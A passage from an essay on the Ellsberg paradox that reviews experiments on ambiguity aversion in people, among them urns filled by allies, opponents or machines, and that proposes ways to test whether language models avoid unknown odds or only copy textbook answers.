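Halevy also considers a habit that could produce these prices. Outside the laboratory, several risks often come from the same source and turn out well or badly together. A cautious person might learn to avoid such sources and then apply the rule to an urn that will have only one draw. This resembles Schneeweiss's idea that people judge a single draw as if there would be many. About a third of Halevy's subjects set prices that fit this habit, but another third set prices that fit a different theory, in which people handle two-step odds incorrectly without thinking about bundles of risks.

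Later evidence for the link is weaker. In *Experiments on Compound Risk in Relation to Simple Risk and to Ambiguity*, Abdellaoui, Klibanoff and Placido (2015) ran a similar test on 115 students in France with a €50 prize. A participant filled the unknown urn by drawing two balls, unseen, from a bag of 12, so even the experimenters didn't know its contents.

| | Halevy | Abdellaoui and colleagues |
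|---|---|---|
| Valued all the known-odds bets equally | 23 | 17 |
| Of these, valued the unknown urn differently | 1 | 4 |
| Valued the unknown urn the same as the simple known urn | 28 | 30 |
| Of these, valued the known-odds bets unequally | 6 | 17 |

All four exceptions in the French experiment were advanced engineering students from an elite school. They handled the two-step odds correctly but still avoided the unknown urn, as a credal set would predict. The engineers as a group were also less likely than the other students to be neutral about the unknown urn (20% against 37.5%). If avoidance came only from poor arithmetic, mathematical training should have reduced it. Abdellaoui and colleagues also cite a later result by Halevy in which 20% to 30% of subjects were still not neutral about unknown odds after being taught to combine probabilities.

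The difficulty of the arithmetic also seems to matter. According to *Ellsberg Re-revisited* (2016), most students and policy makers combined two-step odds correctly when the odds were simple enough. Attitudes to ambiguity were more closely tied to two-step bets in which one step had no stated probabilities.

### A single prior with a dislike of complexity

Kovářík, Levin and Wang (2016), in *Ellsberg Paradox*, put the dislike of complexity into a formula. Their agent makes a single estimate θ of its chance of winning a complex bet, then subtracts a fixed cost δ from the prize whether it wins or loses. If a win pays *H* and a loss pays *L*, the agent prefers the complex bet to a simple one with even odds only when

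θ > ½ + δ/(*H* − *L*).

Suppose the prize is $100 or nothing and δ is $6. A complexity-averse agent that thinks red and black are equally likely values a bet on either color from the unknown urn at $44, so its matching probability is 0.44. The maxmin agent with a set from 0.44 to 0.56 gives the same answers, and so does the suspicious agent. If the prize doubles to $200, the complexity-averse agent values the bet at $94 and its matching probability rises to 0.47, while the maxmin agent's stays at 0.44. The suspicious agent's might fall, since a larger prize gives someone more reason to cheat.

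Kovářík and colleagues asked 717 students to rank four bets that had the same chance of winning if the unknown balls were equally likely to be either color. In one version, 81% preferred the known urn to the unknown one, and 70% preferred the known urn to a bet in which a coin toss chose between two bags with known contents. Doubling the top prize had little clear effect. The only significant change, which went against the basic formula, was that the share preferring the unknown urn to the known one fell from 20% to 11% in the version with simpler bets. The researchers suggest that higher stakes made people think harder. That may be true, but this explanation also makes the theory more difficult to refute.

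Complexity is probably not the whole explanation. In the simpler version, the unknown urn held one ball of unknown color and one that the subject had chosen, so only two mixes were possible. About 80% of subjects still preferred the known urn at the lower prize. Kovářík and colleagues themselves present dislike of complexity as a separate force alongside ambiguity aversion.

They also point to an experiment by Chew and colleagues (2013) that is hard to explain by fear that the urn holds a bad mix. An urn of 100 balls held either *n* red balls or 100 − *n*, and subjects didn't know the odds of each. As *n* rose from 50, people offered less for the bet. But at *n* = 100, when the balls were either all red or all black, they offered about as much as for the known urn. The objective maxmin rule values this bet at zero, and someone hostile filling the urn could make it a certain loss. This bet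 is simpler than the others, though, because only one thing is unknown.

### Whether confusion explains the simple bet

The main reply is that mistakes in complicated bets needn't explain choices in simple ones. It's easy to see that an unknown urn might hold few red balls, but it takes some algebra or trial and error to see that *p*² + (1 − *p*)² never falls below one half. So a belief about the urn could still explain why a person avoids the one-ball bet, even if they then carry the same caution over to the two-ball bet, where it no longer makes sense.

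In an earlier version of the two-ball paper, *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox* (2022), Jabarian and Lazarus propose a test that would help settle this. The unknown urn would hold 100 balls, at least 50 of them red, and drawing red would win. They expect people to choose it over a known urn with 50 red balls. If they are right, people don't avoid unknown odds when the benefit is obvious, and the two-ball result depends on the benefit being hidden.

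Kuzmics and colleagues prefer one explanation for both kinds of bet. They asked their subjects what they would have chosen without the free draws. Of the 17 who had taken the known urn after both mixed pairs, 15 said they would still take it, compared with 2 of the 9 whose plans fit a single prior. The researchers add that few real decisions are as simple as Ellsberg's, so a useful theory should also cover harder ones. The overlap suggests that the same tendency drives both choices, but that tendency could be a habit or a belief that people apply too widely.

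The team's later experiment with the coin bet suggests otherwise. The videos about the coin reduced choices of the known urn only where that choice was dominated. If confusion had caused both the dominated choices and the original one, the videos should have reduced both. The groups were small, so this supports the reply only modestly. Together with the engineers' results, though, it makes confusion a better explanation of the dominated choices than of the original one.

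### Copied answers in language models

For a language model that reasons before it answers, imitation is a more likely explanation than arithmetic, because the two-ball formula is easy for current models. Textbooks, encyclopedias and many articles retell Ellsberg's problem and report that most people take the known urn. The training data of a model trained on a large part of the web almost certainly includes the problem, often with the same 50 red and 50 black balls that Bini and colleagues used in their prompt.

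Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, studied how readily models copy reported human behavior. They tested GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, both old models by late 2026. In one study, they told the models that two invented currencies had equal value but that people preferred one of them. The models then chose between a fixed sum in one currency and a lottery that paid in either currency. When the fixed sum was worth as much as the lottery, the human preference affected the choice in 37.5% of runs. When following that preference meant giving up half the expected value, it still affected the choice in 17%.

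The copying didn't depend on sound evidence about what people wanted. In another study, the models read that people preferred 12 units of one currency to 11 of the other. The effect was about as large, even though this preference doesn't show that people liked the first currency better. In a third study, the models read about an invented experiment whose subjects were either more sensitive to losses than to gains or the reverse. The models shifted toward the behavior they had read about, by about the same amount whether the experiment had 43 subjects or 10,583.

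Scientific papers had this effect even when they described the behavior as a bias. With no abstract to read, GPT-4o weighed losses 1.09 times as heavily as gains. After it read the abstract of a review that found a ratio of 1.96 in people, its own ratio was 1.79. After an abstract that reported a ratio of 1.07, it was 1.04.

If the same thing happens during training, decades of papers on Ellsberg's paradox, including papers that call avoiding the unknown urn irrational, could teach a model to avoid it. But none of these studies involved urns, and Yechiam and Tarabeih put the reports in the prompt, which models may treat differently from training text. The prompts with the abstracts also included an instruction to answer using only the information provided, so part of the copying came from following that instruction.

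Their results suggest that copying is most likely when it costs little. In the currency studies, it weakened as it became more expensive. When GPT-4o answered a set of loss-and-gain lotteries together instead of one at a time, the copying appeared only where the loss and gain were equal, and there it cost nothing on average. Copying also costs nothing on average in the standard urn bet for an agent with a single prior of one half.

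Dominated bets remove this advantage. The table shows what each reading predicts when the alternative is a known urn with 49 winning balls in 100. These predictions hold if the agents trust the stated facts and the draws, and if the maxmin and suspicious agents value the ordinary unknown urn at 0.44.

| Other urn | Maxmin rule | Bet-dependent suspicion | Dislike of complexity | Copied answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
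| One ball, mix not stated | Known urn | Known urn | Known urn | Known urn |
| One ball, at least 50 winning balls | Other urn | Other urn | Depends on the cost | Known urn, if the model follows the familiar wording |
| Two matching balls, mix not stated | Other urn | Other urn | Known urn, if the model guesses an even chance and the cost is large enough | Unclear |
| One ball, mix set by a fair lottery | Other urn | Other urn | Known urn, if the cost is large enough | Unclear |

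The urn with at least 50 winning balls is the most useful of these for a language model, because it needs no calculation and the prompt can otherwise match Ellsberg's wording almost exactly. A model that still takes the known urn isn't avoiding a worse chance of winning, since no possible mix in the other urn gives one. The researcher should also ask the model, in separate runs, which urn has the better chance of winning. If it correctly names the other urn but still picks the known one, misunderstanding is an unlikely explanation.

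A model that takes the other urn in all three dominated bets could still be copying a standard answer in the ordinary bet, because it may calculate only when a question is unfamiliar. To check, a researcher can keep the ordinary bet and its odds but replace the urns and colored balls with something less recognizable, such as two boxes of numbered tickets. If the avoidance disappears, the model was probably responding to the familiar wording, since a credal set or a suspicion about the contents should apply to tickets as much as to balls.

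## Whether the avoidance is a strict preference with a price

A model with a single prior of one half may take the known urn every time only because the prompt forces it to pick one. An experimenter can check for this by letting the model report a tie, or by making the known urn worse until the model switches to the unknown one. The second method also measures how much the model would give up to avoid the unknown urn.

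### Letting the model report a tie

*Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) presents the two-urn problem with "indifferent" as a permitted answer. Most people give that answer when they choose between red and black within either urn. A model that would only be breaking a tie between the urns can give it when choosing between them.

Even on its own, the question about the two colors in the unknown urn tests for a fixed pessimism about red. A model with that belief should prefer to bet on black, so one that answers "indifferent" probably doesn't hold it, although it may still expect someone to stack the urn against whichever color it picks.

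With this method, a model that has learned to disclaim preferences might answer "indifferent" to everything, so the experimenter should also offer two known urns with plainly different odds and check that the model picks the better one. Levi's agent, which cannot rank the known urn against the ambiguous one, might also call itself indifferent, but a small change in the known urn's odds can distinguish it from an agent that really is indifferent, as described earlier.

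### Lowering the known chance

Suppose the known urn holds 50 winning balls in 100, then 49, then 45, and so on. An agent that was only breaking ties switches to the unknown urn at 49, while one willing to give up some chance of winning switches later. An agent's matching probability is the known chance of winning at which it is indifferent between the two urns. *Partial Law Invariance and Risk Measures* (2024) gives a typical question for finding it: would you prefer $1 if the event happens, or $1 with probability *p*?

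The experimenter needs one matching probability for red and one for black. For an expected-utility agent with a fixed prior, these are its probabilities of red and black, so they add to 1. Under the maxmin rule, each one is that color's lowest probability in the credal set, so the sum falls short of 1 by the width of the set.

| Reading | Red | Black | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prior of one half, ties go to the known urn | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
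| Fixed pessimism about red | 0.44 | 0.56 | 1 |
| Maxmin rule, set from 0.44 to 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| Bet-dependent suspicion | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.88 |

A sum clearly below 1 rules out the first two rows. The experimenter doesn't need exact matching probabilities to show this. If a model strictly prefers a known urn with 49 winning balls out of 100 to the unknown urn, whichever color wins, each matching probability is below 0.49 and the sum is below 0.98. If it still does so with 45 winning balls, the sum is below 0.90.

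More precise measurement would not separate the last two rows. The smooth model, the repeated-sampling account and a dislike of complexity can also produce a sum below 1. A model that repeats a textbook answer has no particular matching probability. It might switch at 49 because the question no longer resembles the textbook one, or keep choosing the known urn long after its odds have become poor.

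The scale used to measure the price also matters, because risk aversion can produce a shortfall in dollars without any aversion to ambiguity. Suppose an agent has a single prior of one half, but its utility is the square root of the money it receives. It values an even chance of $100 at $25, because the square root of 25 is half the square root of 100. Its prices for red and black then add up to $50 instead of $100, although its probabilities add up to 1. Matching probabilities avoid this problem because both bets have the same prize.

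*Eliciting ambiguity with mixing bets* (2019) describes a way to find a range of probabilities from choices alone. Applied to the unknown urn, it offers three options for some number *q* between 0 and 1:

- a red ticket, which pays with probability *q* if the ball is red;
- a black ticket, which pays with probability 1 − *q* if the ball is black;
- a plain lottery, which pays with probability *q*(1 − *q*) whatever the ball.

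With *q* at 0.48, an agent that gives red a probability of one half values the red ticket at 0.24, the black ticket at 0.26 and the lottery at just under 0.25, so it takes the black ticket. The maxmin agent, whose probabilities for red range from 0.44 to 0.56, values the red ticket at about 0.21 and the black ticket at about 0.23, so it takes the lottery, as it does whenever 1 − *q* lies between 0.44 and 0.56. An expected-utility agent with a fixed prior never strictly prefers the lottery, because one of the tickets is always at least as good.

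This method has the same limit as the matching probability. The range of *q* over which an agent takes the lottery depends on both how much ambiguity the agent perceives and how much it dislikes ambiguity. *Eliciting ambiguity with mixing bets* concludes that the two can't be separated without further assumptions. An agent with bet-dependent suspicion that gives each color a 0.44 chance of winning would take the lottery over the same range.

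### How much people give up

Binmore and colleagues measured these switching points with cards instead of balls. Each deck held a stated share of red cards, and the rest were black or white in an unknown mix. Subjects chose between red and black as the winning color, starting with a deck that was one-third red. If a subject chose black, the next deck held more red, and if the subject chose red, it held less. After three choices, the researchers could place the share of red at which the subject was indifferent, *r*₁, within a narrow interval.

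They then did the same for two-color bets, "black or white" against "red or white", and called that switching point *r*₂. At *r*₁, betting on black is as good as a known chance of *r*₁. At *r*₂, betting against black (on "red or white") is as good as a known chance of 1 − *r*₂. These two chances add up to 1 only if *r*₁ equals *r*₂, so the experiment is a three-color version of the test with sums. For an agent with a single prior that treats black and white alike, both switching points are one third. Under the objective maxmin rule, *r*₁ is 0 and *r*₂ is one half.

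In about a third of the observations, both switching points were around one third. The objective maxmin rule did very badly. Averaged across subjects, *r*₂ exceeded *r*₁ by only 0.011, although individual averages ranged from −0.41 to 0.46.

Someone who merely thought black was scarce would have a low *r*₁, just as an ambiguity-averse person would, so Binmore and colleagues required both an *r*₁ below one third and an *r*₂ above one third. In the third version of the experiment, 73% of observations met the first condition, which on its own looks like strong ambiguity aversion. Only 48% met the second, whatever their *r*₁.

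They also asked whether error could explain the remaining aversion. They modeled subjects who had a single switching point for both kinds of bet but sometimes gave the wrong answer. The model fit best when subjects followed their underlying preference 90% of the time if it favored the known odds and 80% of the time if it favored the unknown ones. A version with equal error rates fit the data less well, but the researchers could not reject it at the 5% level. If a language model's answers vary from run to run, errors that lean toward the known urn could likewise produce a small shortfall in the sum.

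The results also differed significantly between the first version, which described a bet as "not red", and the second, which described it as "black and white", though the two versions also used different laboratories and subject pools. Binmore and colleagues suggest that aversion was low partly because they worked hard to allay suspicion of cheating, and partly because they counted subjects as averse only if they showed aversion in two related choices.

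*Ambiguity Attitudes* (Charness, Karni and Levin, 2012) reports a similar result with envelopes of 36 paper slips. Between 9 and 14 slips were red, and the rest were green or blue in an unknown mix. For each envelope, subjects could bet $10 on any of the three colors. The researchers classified 60.2% of subjects as neutral, 8.1% as ambiguity averse and 11.8% as ambiguity seeking. A further 19.5% fitted none of these categories.

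The figure for aversion is fairly reliable. With 11 red slips, green and blue share the other 25, so under any single prior at least one of them has an expected count of 12.5 or more. Someone who bets on red therefore gives up at least 1.5 chances in 36, or about four percentage points. The figure for ambiguity seeking is less reliable, because with 13 red slips, a subject who thinks green is much more common than blue has a reason to bet on green even without seeking ambiguity.

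Aversion became significantly more common when the experimenters named the unknown color instead of letting subjects pick it. Charness and colleagues see this as a sign of suspicion, and they may be right, but fixed pessimism about one color would have the same effect, because a subject who thinks green is scarce can bet on blue only when allowed to choose.

The step-by-step method is easier to use with a language model. Binmore and colleagues worried that a subject might answer falsely to reach more attractive bets later in the sequence. A researcher can give a model each step in a separate run, so it has no later questions to plan for. The researcher can also repeat each step and plot the share of runs in which the model takes the known urn at each number of winning balls. If this curve falls steadily as the known urn's odds get worse, the point where it crosses one half is a reasonable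 estimate of the matching probability. A model whose curve jumps up and down would belong with the 19.5%.

### Rating disbelief instead of betting

The lowest recent estimate of aversion comes from an experiment without bets. In *What I Disbelieve*, Go and Anderson (2026) tested the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's theory that people grade their disbelief in whole numbers, starting at zero for no disbelief. They asked 209 students to imagine Ellsberg's three-color urn and rate their disbelief that a ball drawn from it would be red, black, "red or yellow", or "black or yellow".

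Only 6.4% gave ratings that matched Ellsberg's pattern, with red less surprising than black and "black or yellow" less surprising than "red or yellow". Another 3.45% showed the reverse pattern, and 41.38% rated both pairs equally. Go and Anderson suggest that ambiguity aversion may be an artifact of experiments that don't let people express neutrality.

In a follow-up, 290 students gave ratings and then placed hypothetical bets. The pattern appeared in 8.62% of the ratings but in 48.97% of the first-round bets. When the researchers shuffled the ratings among the students, the pattern appeared in about 21% of cases, so the original ratings weren't just noise. Yet a student's ratings barely predicted that student's bets (the correlation was 0.07).

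These results don't show that the students who avoided unknown odds were merely breaking ties. The rating task both allowed neutral answers and replaced a choice between bets with a question about belief. Under the maxmin rule, an agent becomes cautious when it values a bet, so an agent with a wide credal set may find red and black equally unsurprising. An agent with bet-dependent suspicion may also give equal ratings, because nobody has a reason to stack the urn until there is a bet. Both explanations therefore fit balanced ratings followed by cautious bets. Fixed pessimism fits poorly, because a belief that black is scarce should affect both the ratings and the bets.

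The follow-up also let students be neutral while betting. They answered both betting questions four times on one screen, so they could split their answers evenly. The combined figure for Ellsberg's pattern over the four rounds was 1.38%. That figure looks like strong evidence that the first-round choices were ties, but it seems hard to reconcile with the large proportion of students who repeated the same choices in every round.

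Repeated bets can also hide a real aversion. A student who bets on black in one question and on "red or yellow" in the other has covered every color. *Randomize at your own Risk* measured the effect of such hedging in an experiment that paid for one randomly drawn choice. According to Dembo and colleagues' summary, this payment method roughly halved the measured aversion. For a language model, separate runs with an explicit "indifferent" option would test for ties without encouraging hedging.

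### Fifty choices from each person

In the data that Dembo and colleagues analyzed, each subject divided a budget 50 times between the security with a known one-third chance and the two with unknown chances, at prices that changed every time. These repeated choices can show whether a person's behavior fits any consistent preference, which a few switching points cannot.

The color swap has a counterpart in these data. Suppose a subject buys more of the known security than of a cheaper unknown one. A single prior can explain this only if it gives the cheaper security less than a one-third chance of paying. If the two unknown securities then swap prices and the subject again buys more of the known security than of the cheaper unknown one, the other unknown security must also have less than a one-third chance. But the two chances add up to two thirds, so they can't both be below one third.

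To handle mistakes, the researchers calculated how much they would have to shrink every budget before a subject's choices fitted a given theory. A score of 0.9 means that the subject wasted up to 10% of the budget by that theory's standard. They compared several theories:

- Expected utility with equal chances for all three securities gave 28.6% of subjects a score above 0.9.
- A broad class that includes the main multiple-prior theories gave 68.2% such a score. It treats the two unknown securities alike but lets the agent act as if the split between them varied from choice to choice.
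- Lopsided single priors did no better than equal chances, on average or for individuals.

The last result is direct evidence against fixed pessimism as a general explanation in people. A researcher with data on only a few choices usually has to assume that the subject treats the unknown colors alike, but Dembo and colleagues could try every possible split.

A more flexible theory will always fit at least as well as a less flexible one, so the researchers also simulated subjects who chose at random but were as consistent with equal chances as the real ones. Allowing the split to vary improved the fit more for real subjects than for simulated ones, so the departures from a single prior were not just noise. A researcher could use a language model's answers to 50 such questions to measure its inconsistency in the same way, before attributing the remaining departures to an attitude toward ambiguity.

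Bet-dependent suspicion also predicts the improvement, which the researchers read as a sign of genuine ambiguity aversion. In one of their examples, an agent gives a weight of 1/2 to whichever unknown security it holds less of, 1/3 to the known security and 1/6 to the other unknown one. The maxmin rule produces these weights if the chance that each unknown security pays off ranges from 1/6 to 1/2. So does a rule that allows every possible split between the unknown securities and puts three quarters of the weight on the worst case and one quarter on the best.

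A suspicious agent with a single prior can have the same weights. It will if it sees an even chance that someone will shift the whole two thirds to the security it holds less of, and otherwise expects an equal split. That security's chance of paying is then ½ × 2/3 + ½ × 1/3 = 1/2. This agent would make the same purchase as the maxmin agent in all 50 rounds and in any further ones. More choices of this kind make the measurement more precise, but they can't separate the two readings while the story about the filler stays the same.

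### When choices and prices disagree

All of these methods assume that the chooser has a single ranking of the bets, which different questions can reveal. That assumption is doubtful for language models. The 25,920-call experiment described earlier measured how often four models' choices between gambles conflicted with the prices the models put on those gambles.

The study used 28 pairs in which one gamble offered a high chance of a small payoff and the other a low chance of a large one. For each pair, the author calculated how often a randomly drawn choice would disagree with a randomly drawn pair of prices. In the main format, the disagreement rate was 48.4% at the models' lowest reasoning settings and 30.7% at the highest. In most of these disagreements, the models chose the gamble that was more likely to pay but put a higher price on the one with the larger payoff.

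Random variation alone can make some choices and prices disagree. Suppose a model chooses the likelier gamble in 80% of runs but prices it higher in only 35%. At least 45% of the pairs must then disagree, however the runs are paired. In the experiment, this minimum was 34.2% at the lowest reasoning settings and 27.1% at the highest. More reasoning reduced the disagreement, but a substantial part remained that noise in the pairing can't explain.

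The result may not apply fully to urns. The author suggests that asking for a choice draws attention to the probabilities, while asking for a price draws attention to the payoffs. The models were much more consistent when one gamble was plainly better than the other. Ellsberg's two urns offer the same prize, so a model choosing between them doesn't have to trade a larger prize against a better chance. But when it states a dollar value for an urn, it must weigh a sum of money against a chance.

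People also give conflicting answers about unknown odds. *Preference Reversals for Ambiguity Aversion* reports such conflicts even when the researchers kept the psychological circumstances and the information constant. According to the paper, people who state a willingness to pay judge the bet against a different reference point, so their dislike of losses affects the price. Measurements based on willingness to pay therefore overstate ambiguity aversion. A language model's prices could be wrong in either direction.

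A dollar price from a language model is therefore weak evidence of how strongly it avoids the unknown urn. A matching probability found through repeated choices is better, because every question has the same form and the same prize. Asking the model directly which known chance would be equally good is less reliable, since it could calculate an answer of 50% and still choose a known urn with 45 winning balls over the unknown one.

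The experimenter can check the model's choices against the prices it puts on the bets. Suppose a model chooses the known urn with 45 winning balls, whichever color it is betting on, but in other runs puts a higher price on the bet from the unknown urn. The maxmin rule and expected utility both assume a single ranking of the bets, so neither a credal set nor a suspicious prior would explain both answers. The matching probability would then predict the model's choices between urns but would be poor evidence of the model's beliefs.

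## Whether the avoidance depends on who fills the urn

Questions about price can't separate the suspicious agent from the maxmin agent, so some experimenters have changed who or what fills the urn. When the filler has no motive or no opportunity to cheat, only the suspicious agent should stop avoiding the unknown urn.

Ellsberg knew that his test depended on who had filled the urn. In his doctoral thesis, he asked readers to imagine that the person offering the bets had not set the mix and knew no more about it than they did. Dominiak and Duersch know of no experiment that fully meets these conditions. The experimenter usually both fills the urn and pays the winners.

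### An ally, an opponent or the experimenter

Dominiak and Duersch varied the filler in an experiment at the University of Heidelberg. Their three-color urn held 30 balls, of which 10 were red. Participants made Ellsberg's two usual choices, and each winning bet paid €4. There were three kinds of filler:

- An ally: another participant added 20 black and yellow balls in any combination and earned whatever the chooser won.
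- An opponent: another participant filled the urn in the same way but started with €12 and lost whatever the chooser won.
- The experimenter: the instructions gave no explanation of how the experimenter had chosen the mix.

When an ally filled the urn, 22.6% of the 31 choosers took the known odds both times, compared with 48.5% of 33 when an opponent filled it and 57.5% of 40 when the experimenter did. The ally's figure is significantly lower than each of the other two, which could differ from each other by chance. Dominiak and Duersch conclude that people see the standard experiment as a game against the experimenter. They add that Kühberger and Perner (2003), who asked people to imagine playing with or against the filler, found broadly similar results.

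This is the best evidence from people that suspicion matters. But besides having no motive to cheat, an ally has a reason to add balls of only one color, so that the chooser has something to guess. Fillers did use a single color significantly more often when they were allies. Guessing hardly helped, because 62.5% of the choosers who tried to match their ally bet on black, while 52.9% of the fillers who used one color used black, which gives about a 51% chance of a match. The choosers couldn't have known this, though, and anyone with a strong hunch that the ally would pick black had a reason to bet on black under any of the theories.

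Dominiak and Duersch argue that the maxmin rule predicts no difference between the groups, because everyone had the same information about the urn. That is true only if the filler's motives don't affect the credal set, which the subjective form of the rule doesn't require. They also consider whether a friendly filler might lead people to value each bet by its best case instead of its worst. These people would take the unknown odds in both choices. The share who did so never differed significantly between groups, while bets that consistently favored black or yellow became more common.

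The opponent's urn fits the suspicious reading less well than it appears to from the percentages. The fillers handed in their urns before seeing the bets, and both bets used the same urn, so no mix could hurt every combination of choices. In the equilibrium of this game, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, the opponent adds 10 black and 10 yellow balls, which gives all four combinations of bets the same expected payoff. People who fear such an opponent may therefore choose the known odds, but they don't have to. Of those who faced an opponent, 45.5% consistently favored one of the unknown colors, which the equilibrium does not predict if players don't randomize.

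### Urns filled by other participants

Chen (2024), in *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference?*, suspects that people are reacting to what the experimenter knows. Like Morris, Chen thinks people are sensibly cautious toward better-informed parties and stay cautious in the laboratory. Chen therefore let participants determine the unknown odds themselves.

In the first part of the study, 418 people in 16 sessions in Zurich each chose one of two symbols, such as a heart and a smiley, to send to the others. This choice did not affect their own winnings. Each participant's winning symbol was the one that most of the others had chosen. The participants valued four bets, one on each symbol and one on each side of an ordinary coin. In 14 of the 16 sessions, the bets on the symbols were more popular than those on the coin.

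Chen then ran five sessions, paying out the chosen bets in real money. Each participant had a virtual urn with one ball for every other person in the session, marked with the symbol that person had chosen. In a session with 30 people, 63% bet on a symbol from this urn and 37% on the option with known even odds. Chen concludes that few people, if any, are ambiguity averse to an economically meaningful extent.

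A single prior predicts this result. Whatever the chance of a heart, either the heart or the smiley has at least an even chance, so a person with any hunch about which is more likely should bet on a symbol. A maxmin agent whose credal set runs from 0.44 to 0.56 should instead take the coin. The result is therefore evidence that most of these participants did not have a credal set balanced around one half.

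The design removes the experimenter's private knowledge, but participants may still have had lopsided beliefs. They had just chosen a symbol themselves, which gave them some insight into others' choices, and they probably expected others to think as they did. In the first part, those who chose a given symbol were about 48 percentage points more likely to bet on it. Someone who believes the chance of a heart lies between 0.52 and 0.70 can follow the maxmin rule and still bet on the heart. Chen accepts that confidence in being similar to others may have outweighed a small aversion to ambiguity.

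Chen also had no parallel group that bet on an urn filled by the experimenter and instead compares these results with those of earlier experiments, so some of the difference could come from the format. Chen does cite an experiment by Li and colleagues (2020) in which fellow participants also filled the urn and ambiguity aversion was absent.

### Machines and blind draws

A machine has no motives for the chooser to guess at. Oechssler and Roomets used one in the experiment described earlier, in which each student chose once between a known color, with 9 of the 30 marbles, and one of two unknown colors. Their machine was an irregular Galton box, an upright board studded with nails. Rubber balls bounce down the board into bags at the bottom.

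The students hammered in the nails themselves before they knew what the board was for, and the experimenters used a new board in each session. After everyone had chosen, a student dropped 21 balls into the machine. The number that landed in white bags set the number of yellow marbles, and the number that landed in black bags set the number of blue ones. The experimenters could not have tested the finished machine beforehand, so they did not know the odds either.

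With the machine, 45.5% of 121 students chose the known color, compared with 37.7% of 53 students in a control group who heard only that the numbers of blue and yellow marbles were unknown. A purely suspicious student should not have avoided the unknown colors with the machine, because each then had an expected 10.5 marbles against 9 of the known color. Avoidance was no lower with the machine than in the control group, and although the groups are small, a standard confidence interval for the difference rules out a fall of more than about 8 percentage points.

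The students' own opinions support the same conclusion. After choosing, they said whether they thought the experimenters could have manipulated the mix. Those who thought this impossible chose the known color only about 5 percentage points less often than the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

The comparison is open to three objections. Oechssler and Roomets ran out of suitable students in Heidelberg and recruited extra ones in Mannheim for the control group. Chen notes that students read that the machine was meant to make the contents unpredictable, which might have encouraged them to avoid those colors. The control group may also have had little to suspect. Everyone in it knew that half the room could bet on blue and the other half on yellow, all using the same bag, so an experimenter who left out blue marbles to save money would have helped the students betting on yellow.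 The lack of a difference between the groups is therefore weaker evidence than the rate of avoidance in both. About four in ten students gave up a better expected chance of winning when they had little reason to fear being cheated.

In other experiments, someone filled the urn blindly. Chen reports that Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann had a student assistant draw the contents from an opaque bag without looking. They still found the usual aversion for moderately likely gains. The French experiment on two-step odds also used a blind draw. The four engineering students who handled those odds correctly still avoided the unknown urn, even though nobody had chosen its contents.

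A determined skeptic can distrust any of these procedures. Dominiak and Duersch point out that the experimenter still picks the mechanism and pays the winners, so participants may think the experimenter knows more about the mechanism than they do. The same problem affects bets on natural events, such as the temperature in a distant city, because the experimenter could have looked up the records. It also affects the bingo blower, a transparent machine that tumbles balls in full view, because someone had to fill it. Andersson, Castillo and Wengström (2024), in *The Virtual Bingo Blower*, offer an open-source version for computer experiments, where participants must trust the software instead.

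Making the process too transparent creates the opposite problem, an urn with known odds. Trautmann and Zeckhauser (2013) had blindfolded participants fill the unknown urn themselves from a box of 50 red and 50 black chips, and Chen objects that anyone can work out the odds from the contents of the box. Stecher and colleagues (2011) avoided this problem by having a computer draw numbers from a distribution whose average never settles, so people can't learn the odds even from a large sample. Chen reports that participants saw 100 charts of 3,000 draws each and still treated the resulting bet differently from one with known odds.

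People also avoid unknown odds in stories that have no urn to fill. White and Perfors (2021), in *Ambiguity aversion in qualitative contexts*, gave participants 24 short descriptions of choices about matters such as work, family, love and health. Participants preferred known to unknown probabilities in the vast majority of them. They also estimated the unknown probabilities, but these estimates rarely predicted how strong the avoidance was in a given story. If people avoided unknown odds because they expected bad ones, avoidance should have been strongest in the stories with the most pessimistic estimates. The psychologist Michael Smithson commented that the stories may also differ in how much is at stake, which could hide such a pattern.

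Avoidance fell when an ally filled the urn but not when a machine did. An ally gives a chooser reason to expect better than even odds, while a machine only removes a reason to expect worse. People who avoid unknown odds for reasons other than suspicion may need an expected advantage before they accept them. This would explain both results without assuming that most people feared being cheated. But the experimenter's urn and an opponent's urn produced similar levels of avoidance, which this account does not explain and which still favors suspicion.

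### Fear of cheating and fear of judgment

A person may also worry about what the experimenter will think of the choice. In *Psychological sources of ambiguity avoidance*, Curley, Yates and Abrams (1986) ran five experiments on six possible explanations for avoiding the unknown odds. These included a suspicion that the urn was stacked against the chooser, a wish to avoid regret, a general dislike of uncertainty, and tie-breaking by people who had no preference but had to choose.

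Curley and colleagues tested the hostile-urn explanation by asking participants to imagine filling the unknown bag themselves and to consider whether they could bias it against a player whichever color the player picked. Nobody can do this with a bag filled in advance, because fewer red chips means more black ones. A person who avoids the bag from a vague fear of rigging should find it more attractive after working this out. Curley and colleagues found no support for the explanation. This counts against a belief that the bag was already stacked, but not against a belief that someone might change its contents after hearing the bet.

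Of the six explanations, only the expectation that others would evaluate the decision affected people's choices, leading them to choose the option that was easiest to justify. Avoidance was stronger when others would see the contents of the unknown urn. People may look foolish if they lose on an unknown urn that turns out to hold few winning balls, whereas a loss on a known urn is bad luck.

Developers train many language models to give answers that people rate highly. Such a model could have learned to choose the urn that is easier to defend, without holding a credal set or suspecting whoever fills the urn. Changing the filler would have little effect on its choices, so avoidance that persists with a neutral filler isn't enough to establish a credal set.

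Yiu (2022), in *Curley, Yates & Abrams, 1986*, repeated parts of the study online, with 804 participants after exclusions. This time the evidence supported a hostile urn, anticipated regret and evaluation by others as explanations for the avoidance. The measured effect of hostility was 2.66 on a scale with a maximum of about 3.14.

The wording of the hostile condition makes this result hard to interpret. According to *Reply to decision letter #175*, the replication team's response to reviewers of its plan, participants would read that the mix was "likely to be distributed in a biased manner against you". The reviewer Hayley Jach objected that this sentence gives participants information about the odds. Avoiding the bag is then a good decision, and we would expect it under any of the readings.

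The team replied that the warning should make no difference to people who already believed the bag was stacked against them. By that reasoning, a large effect would suggest that most people are not strongly suspicious without a warning. Dominiak and Duersch's results suggest the opposite, since people avoided the urn no more when an explicit opponent filled it than when the experimenter did. However, their opponent had to fill the urn before seeing the bets, which gives people less to fear than reading that the bag is probably biased.

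### The private coin

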